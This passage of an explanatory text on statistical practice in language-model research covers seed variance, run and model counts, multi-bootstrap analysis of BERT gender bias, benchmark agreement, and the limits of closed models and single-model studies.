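Researchers who can train each method only once can still use a paired test on a large enough test set to show that one trained model is better than the other. Bethard accepts a single seed when resources are extremely limited, if researchers state that they may be underestimating what the method can do.

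Very few runs can also be enough for some claims about methods, because some outcomes vary less than accuracy. In the Greek experiment, the typical length of the model's reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words across the three seeds, compared with about 1,000 words before fine-tuning. Any one of those runs would have shown that fine-tuning shortened the reasoning. A very large lead in accuracy can be convincing too, if other researchers have measured the spread for a similar model on the same task. The spread may differ for the new model, though, since it can change threefold with the learning rate.

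With three runs of each method, a lead has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant. Researchers should publish all three scores, because a single failed run can dominate both the mean and the spread. A non-significant result does not show that the methods are equally good, since three runs would miss most real differences. Alderete and colleagues could claim equivalence because they had set a margin in advance and made enough runs for their interval to fit inside it.

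When researchers can afford only a few runs, dividing them evenly between the two methods makes the comparison more precise. With six runs, three of each method give a difference with a standard error of 0.82 standard deviations. Five runs of the new method and one of the baseline give 1.10, which is worse than two of each. The film-review researchers trained 20 models with their new method. If they had trained the baseline only once, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.51 points. Ten runs of the new method and 11 of the baseline would reduce it to 0.22, although a lead of 0.4 points would still fall just short of significance.

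## What can be concluded from tests on one or a few language models?

Many researchers who study large language models don't train their own, but test models that others have released and compare the answers. In the film-review example, they might ask existing models to list a film's good and bad points before giving a verdict, and measure how much this instruction raises accuracy. Chance then affects the result at two levels, because a model may answer differently when given the same test again, and another model may respond differently to the instruction.

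Suppose that the true gain from the instruction varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a single measurement of the gain has noise of 5 points. If researchers draw m models at random and test each r times, their average gain has a standard error of √(10²/m + 5²/(mr)). They could divide 30 measurements in these ways:

| Models | Measurements of each | Standard error of the average gain (points) |
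|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 1 | 2.0 |

Thirty measurements of one model estimate its gain with a standard error of 0.9 points, but they give no information about how other models respond. The researchers would learn more about language models in general by testing 30 models once each.

### How much a fixed model's score varies

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns, so the same model can give different answers when the random seed changes. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open models 20 times on each of three mathematics tests, changing only the seed. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, each counting for 3.3 points, and by up to 13 on AMC'23,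 which has 40 problems.

The paper describes the swings of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but 15 points is too high. If a model's answers to 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. The larger figures are probably the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

Scores also depended on other details of the set-up. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. One model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even though Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds. They advise at least ten seeds for tests this small.

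In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured how often such variation would reverse a ranking. They tested ten reasoning strategies (procedures around the model, such as searching through a tree of partial solutions) with one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and 12 models with a plain prompt, running each set-up 30 times on six tasks. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles, the best strategy beat the second-best in 77% of runs, and the best model beat the second-best in 88%.

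Researchers who run the two strategies once each therefore have up to a 23% chance of putting them in the wrong order. If the scores are roughly normal, averaging three runs of each would reduce this to about 10%, and averaging five to about 5%.

Scores still varied at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. In several cases they were at least as spread out as at 0.7, so researchers who use a temperature of 0 still need to repeat their tests. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the variation may come from how providers batch requests or from random choices within the strategies, but they did not test these explanations.

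The usual formula may also understate the margin of error. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* points out that results from repeated tests often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially when models work as agents on tasks with many steps.

A study needs more repetitions when its models perform similarly. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues tested eight models three times in each of four conditions, which gave 12 single-run rankings. In 10 of the 12, at least one pair of models was inverted compared with the ranking based on all three runs. This is a demanding standard, because eight models form 28 pairs and a single inversion counts as a disagreement. But each run also counted towards the three-run ranking, so agreement with new runs would probably have been lower. Using two runs instead of one removed about 83% of the inversions.

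Running the models three times instead of once never changed which ones differed significantly from the leader, Grok-4. A single run on 105 problems is enough to separate models as far apart as Grok-4 (79.7%) and third-place Claude Opus 4 (63.8%), but not Grok-4 and o3-mini (77.5%).

### Which claimed training gains survived?

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models whose developers had reported gains from extra training. They ran them all on the same hardware and software, tuned the generation settings for each model, and averaged results over ten random seeds on the smallest tests. Many of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to use the approaches that earned rewards. This table shows some that started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

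| Model | AIME'24 (%) | AIME'25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

(The figures after ± are standard deviations between seeds.)

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, Open-RS1 scored 0.2 points higher than its starting model on AIME'24 and one point lower on AIME'25. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both, and was the only model in this group that Hochlehnert and colleagues said had improved robustly across the tests.

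They interpret FastCuRL's smaller gain on the newer test as overfitting, meaning that its training suited the older problems too closely. The evidence for this is weak, because FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 on AIME'25, a difference of only about one standard error.

Some gains were far too large to be noise. OpenThinker is a Qwen2.5 model that was trained further on worked solutions from a stronger model. Its score rose from 12.3% before that training to 30.5% after it on AIME'24, and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25.

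Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning still lacks a reliable recipe. Running ten seeds per model does little to show how general this conclusion is, because all the models in their standardised comparison derive from one family, Qwen2.5, and nine of the reinforcement-learning models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their own results show that the starting model matters. SimpleRL-Zoo, a reinforcement-learning recipe, raised the AIME'24 score of Qwen2.5-7B by 10.7 points but that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by only 2.0. Seed variation is unlikely to explain this 8.7-point difference, which has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

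*ReasonBENCH* has the same limit. Its 30 runs per strategy are good evidence of which strategies work best with GPT-4.1 Nano, but a different strategy might work better with another model.

### One copy of BERT, or the way of making it

To learn how much models differ when developers follow the same procedure, Sellam and colleagues used the 25 copies of BERT that they had pretrained with different seeds. They also needed a way to combine two kinds of uncertainty, from having only 25 models and from having a limited test set. Their solution, the multi-bootstrap, resamples both:

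1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25, with replacement.
2. Draw a new test set of the original size from the test examples in the same way.
3. Average the scores of all the drawn models on all the drawn examples. If a model appears twice and an example three times, that model's answer to that example counts six times.
4. Repeat this many times, for instance 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates how far the original average may be from the one that unlimited models and examples would give.

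The procedure reuses stored answers, so it requires no further training or testing. To compare two methods, researchers calculate the difference between them in each repetition. The share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign serves as a p-value. If the new method modifies existing models, researchers keep each modified model paired with its original in every draw. If the two methods produce unrelated models, researchers draw the models separately for each method but use the same examples for both.

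Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Their test uses sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between how strongly a model links each occupation with one gender and that occupation's gender balance in US statistics. A score of zero means no relationship.

The 25 models were about equally accurate, with an average of 62.6% and a spread of 1.2 points, but their bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A study of one copy of BERT could have reported almost any bias score in that range and been correct about that copy.

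The researchers then trained each of the 25 models further on text in which they had randomly swapped pronouns such as "he" and "she". The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). It was important to compare each model with its own earlier version, because the scores after this training ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4 and overlapped with the earlier ones. Someone who compared one ordinary BERT with an unrelated BERT trained on swapped pronouns could easily have found more bias in the second.

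They also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start, to see whether this reduced bias further. These models had to be compared as unrelated groups, and the answer depended on which uncertainty the bootstrap included:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Change in bias score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

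Redrawing only the models gives a p-value for a claim about these 60 occupations, while redrawing only the occupations gives one for a claim about these particular models. The broader claim that full training on altered text reduces bias across occupations in general depends on the last row, where the evidence is weak.

If the errors are roughly normal, the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.027 from the models and 0.041 from the occupations. Training hundreds more copies of BERT would remove only the smaller of these errors, so writing sentences about more occupations would improve the study more.

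Even the clear result, the fall from 0.423 to 0.261, applies to one kind of model trained in one way, because all 25 copies have the same architecture, size and training text. They represent what this training procedure produces much better than a single copy does, but they are not a sample of language models in general.

### What three or ten agreeing models show

Suppose that researchers draw three language models at random from all those in existence, and that the instruction to list good and bad points helps all three. If it helps a share p of all models, the chance of three successes is p³. This chance is 5% when p is 0.37, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the instruction helps at least 37% of models. For n models that all show an effect, the lower bound is the n-th root of 0.05:

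| Models tested, all showing the effect | 95% lower bound on the share that show it (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 10 | 74 |
| 20 | 86 |
| 59 | 95 |

If all three tested models show an effect, most models could still lack it. Ten out of ten supports the claim that most models have the effect, but up to a quarter could still lack it. If nine out of ten show it, the share of models with the effect could be as low as 61%.

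The calculation assumes that researchers know for certain whether each model shows the effect. Repeated tests of the same model help here, because a lucky run could otherwise count as a success. The bound also does not measure the size of the effect, which may be large in one model and barely noticeable in another.

### Why real samples are weaker than random ones

Researchers choose language models that are popular, free or small enough for their computers. They don't sample models at random, and no complete list exists to sample from. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what a representative sample of models would be. He describes a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, each of which may affect whether a finding carries over to other models. Ten models with very different architectures could still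 have been trained on much the same web pages.

Models are also related to one another. In the experiment with 20 seeds, five of the six smallest models were made by training the sixth further. If one of those five shows an effect, the others are more likely to show it too, because most of what they learned came from the same weights.

Suppose a study tests ten models from three developers, and models from the same developer always agree. The ten models then provide only three independent observations. If all ten show an effect, the lower bound on the share of developers whose models show it is 37%. Ten independent models would give a lower bound of 74% on the share of models. Real models from one developer do not always agree, so the strength of the evidence would be somewhere between that of three and ten independent observations.

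Correlation between models' results also makes their average less precise. By the formula for correlated training runs, the average of ten results with a correlation of 0.5 is only as precise as the average of 1.8 independent ones.

Researchers do not yet know how alike current models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models' failures are correlated, and that how much models differ in the way they generate answers helps predict this correlation. If so, researchers could choose a more varied set of models by looking at their answers instead of relying on who developed them.

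*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes one of the stronger claims of similarity between models, that their answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. It analyses 2,150 answers from 43 models, shared by the researchers who made that claim, and finds more than two clusters with nearly every method and setting tried. This does not show that the models are independent, because answers can form many clusters and still resemble one another far more than answers from unrelated sources would.

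*The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models on 96 prompts, eight times each, for a total of 80,640 answers. Repeating the prompts lets researchers distinguish a model that always gives the common answer from one that gives it only sometimes. But testing even 105 models cannot show why so many choose the same words. The paper leaves open whether favourites such as "oak" and "serendipity" come from English-language training data or from the models themselves, and proposes repeating the tests in other languages.

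### Where the advice to use ten models comes from

A common rule of thumb is to test at least ten models. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) recommend this specifically for checking whether two benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Developers of a new benchmark often make this comparison to show that it measures the same ability as an established one.

Perlitz and colleagues measured agreement between benchmarks with the Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. The correlation between the benchmarks Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models were included. With few models, the standard deviation of the correlation across different selections of models approached 0.25. A developer could therefore find moderate or strong agreement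 between the same two benchmarks by picking different models.

They advise choosing ten or more models at random, covering a wide range of sizes, architectures and training methods. In their data, selecting models this way reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.20. They also recommend reporting agreement between benchmarks separately for models of similar strength, because benchmarks that all rank strong models above weak ones often rank the best models differently.

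Ten models is a low minimum even for this purpose. When two benchmarks are unrelated, the Spearman rank correlation used here has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. For ten models that is 0.33, so chance alone would put the correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 in 95% of studies.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine published ways of measuring how persuasive a model is. It tested 15 models, which gives a standard error of about 0.27. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine measures, and Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another. The eight methods that gave reliable scores had an average correlation of 0.25 with each other. Part of the disagreement arose because some models refused certain tasks, and refusals were scored as zero.

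A researcher who tested all 15 models with only one of these methods would have had a poor basis for saying which are the most persuasive, despite the respectable number of models. Testing more models does not help if the conclusion depends on the choice of test.

The advice of Perlitz and colleagues concerns how precisely researchers can estimate a correlation across models, so it does not apply directly to other kinds of claim. For example, whether ten models are enough to say that an instruction helps language models in general depends on how much its effect varies and how closely related the models are.

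### Claims that something exists and claims that it is general

One successful model is enough to prove that "a language model can solve this kind of problem", because this claims only that such a model exists. "Language models can solve this kind of problem" is usually a general claim, so supporting it requires a sample of models. Researchers can easily slip from one claim to the other because the wording is almost identical and both are made after the same experiment.

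Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* to decide when researchers can rely on closed models, which are available only through a company's website or a similar service. They accept such models for existence claims and for producing solutions that someone can check, such as a mathematical proof. They consider current closed models unsuitable for most other purposes, for three reasons.

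A company may change a commercial model without notice or withdraw it. One study compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the June versions, and found that performance on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60%. The two versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. *The One-Word Census* notes that researchers can no longer measure retired models through commercial services, and proposes a public archive of answers.

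Researchers who test a chat service cannot tell which part of the product is responsible for an answer. The service may add hidden instructions, filter the output, search the web or call a calculator. If service A does better at arithmetic than service B, it may have a better language model, or it may just have a calculator.

Closed models also give researchers too little information for some tests. To find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and to the same sentence with one error. Most closed services do not provide these probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the model which sentence is correct, but that also tests how well it answers questions about language, and may favour larger models and models trained more to follow instructions.

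Models with published weights avoid much of this, since anyone can keep a copy and run it without the surrounding product. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use them wherever possible, and to record the version and date when they use a closed model. They add that open weights do not guarantee a sound conclusion. For example, a high score may reflect memorization if the test questions were in the training data.

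The argument against relying on results from closed models is strongest for claims about why a model behaves as it does. Some comparisons of performance still seem reliable. If one service leads another by 30 points in tests repeated over several months, an unannounced update is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Researchers could reasonably conclude that the first service was better during that period, although they would not know which part of it made the difference.

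Leaving out closed models also limits what a study can show, because the strongest commercial models may behave differently from those with published weights. Michaelov and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting a closed model as a benchmark for what is achievable.

### What one model is good for

Testing just one model is a weakness only if the researchers or their readers generalise from it. Testing one model can show that something exists or that a general claim is false. For example, if a paper states that only models with more than 100 billion parameters can do a certain task, one smaller model that does it reliably disproves the claim. But one model's failure does not show that no language model can do the task. The finding may also soon be out of date, since newer models are often released before a study is published.

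Researchers who find one model that seems able to do a task still have to rule out luck. If they test 40 models that can only guess, on average two will score significantly above chance at the 0.05 level. They should test the best model again on new questions before publishing its result as proof that a model can do the task.

A close study of one model can also reveal how it works in a way that a survey of 50 could not. Trott compares such work to case studies in other sciences, which have value even when nobody intends to generalise from them. If researchers want to generalise, he suggests that they specify what should carry over to other models. In another model, a mechanism might do the same job, appear at a similar point in training, occupy a similar position in the network, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to a similar pattern in the weights.

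Trott tested two of these with attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step. Some heads focus on the token just before the current one. He looked for these heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each size. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, and a single curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the most focused head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions in the network were considerably less consistent between seeds, and especially between sizes.

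Someone studying a single Pythia model could have reported both the timing and the position accurately, but could not have known that the timing would carry over to other models better than the position. The study would have supplied a hypothesis that could only be tested on other models. Because the Pythia models share their design and training data, the result may not hold for other model families.

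Some models also matter in their own right. Hundreds of millions of people use products such as ChatGPT, so a study showing that one of them gives dangerous medical advice is important even if no other model does the same. Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers who study effects on society should generally test the systems people use, including their hidden instructions and filters. Researchers need many conversations with the deployed product to estimate how often a problem occurs, and need to repeat the test when the company replaces the model.
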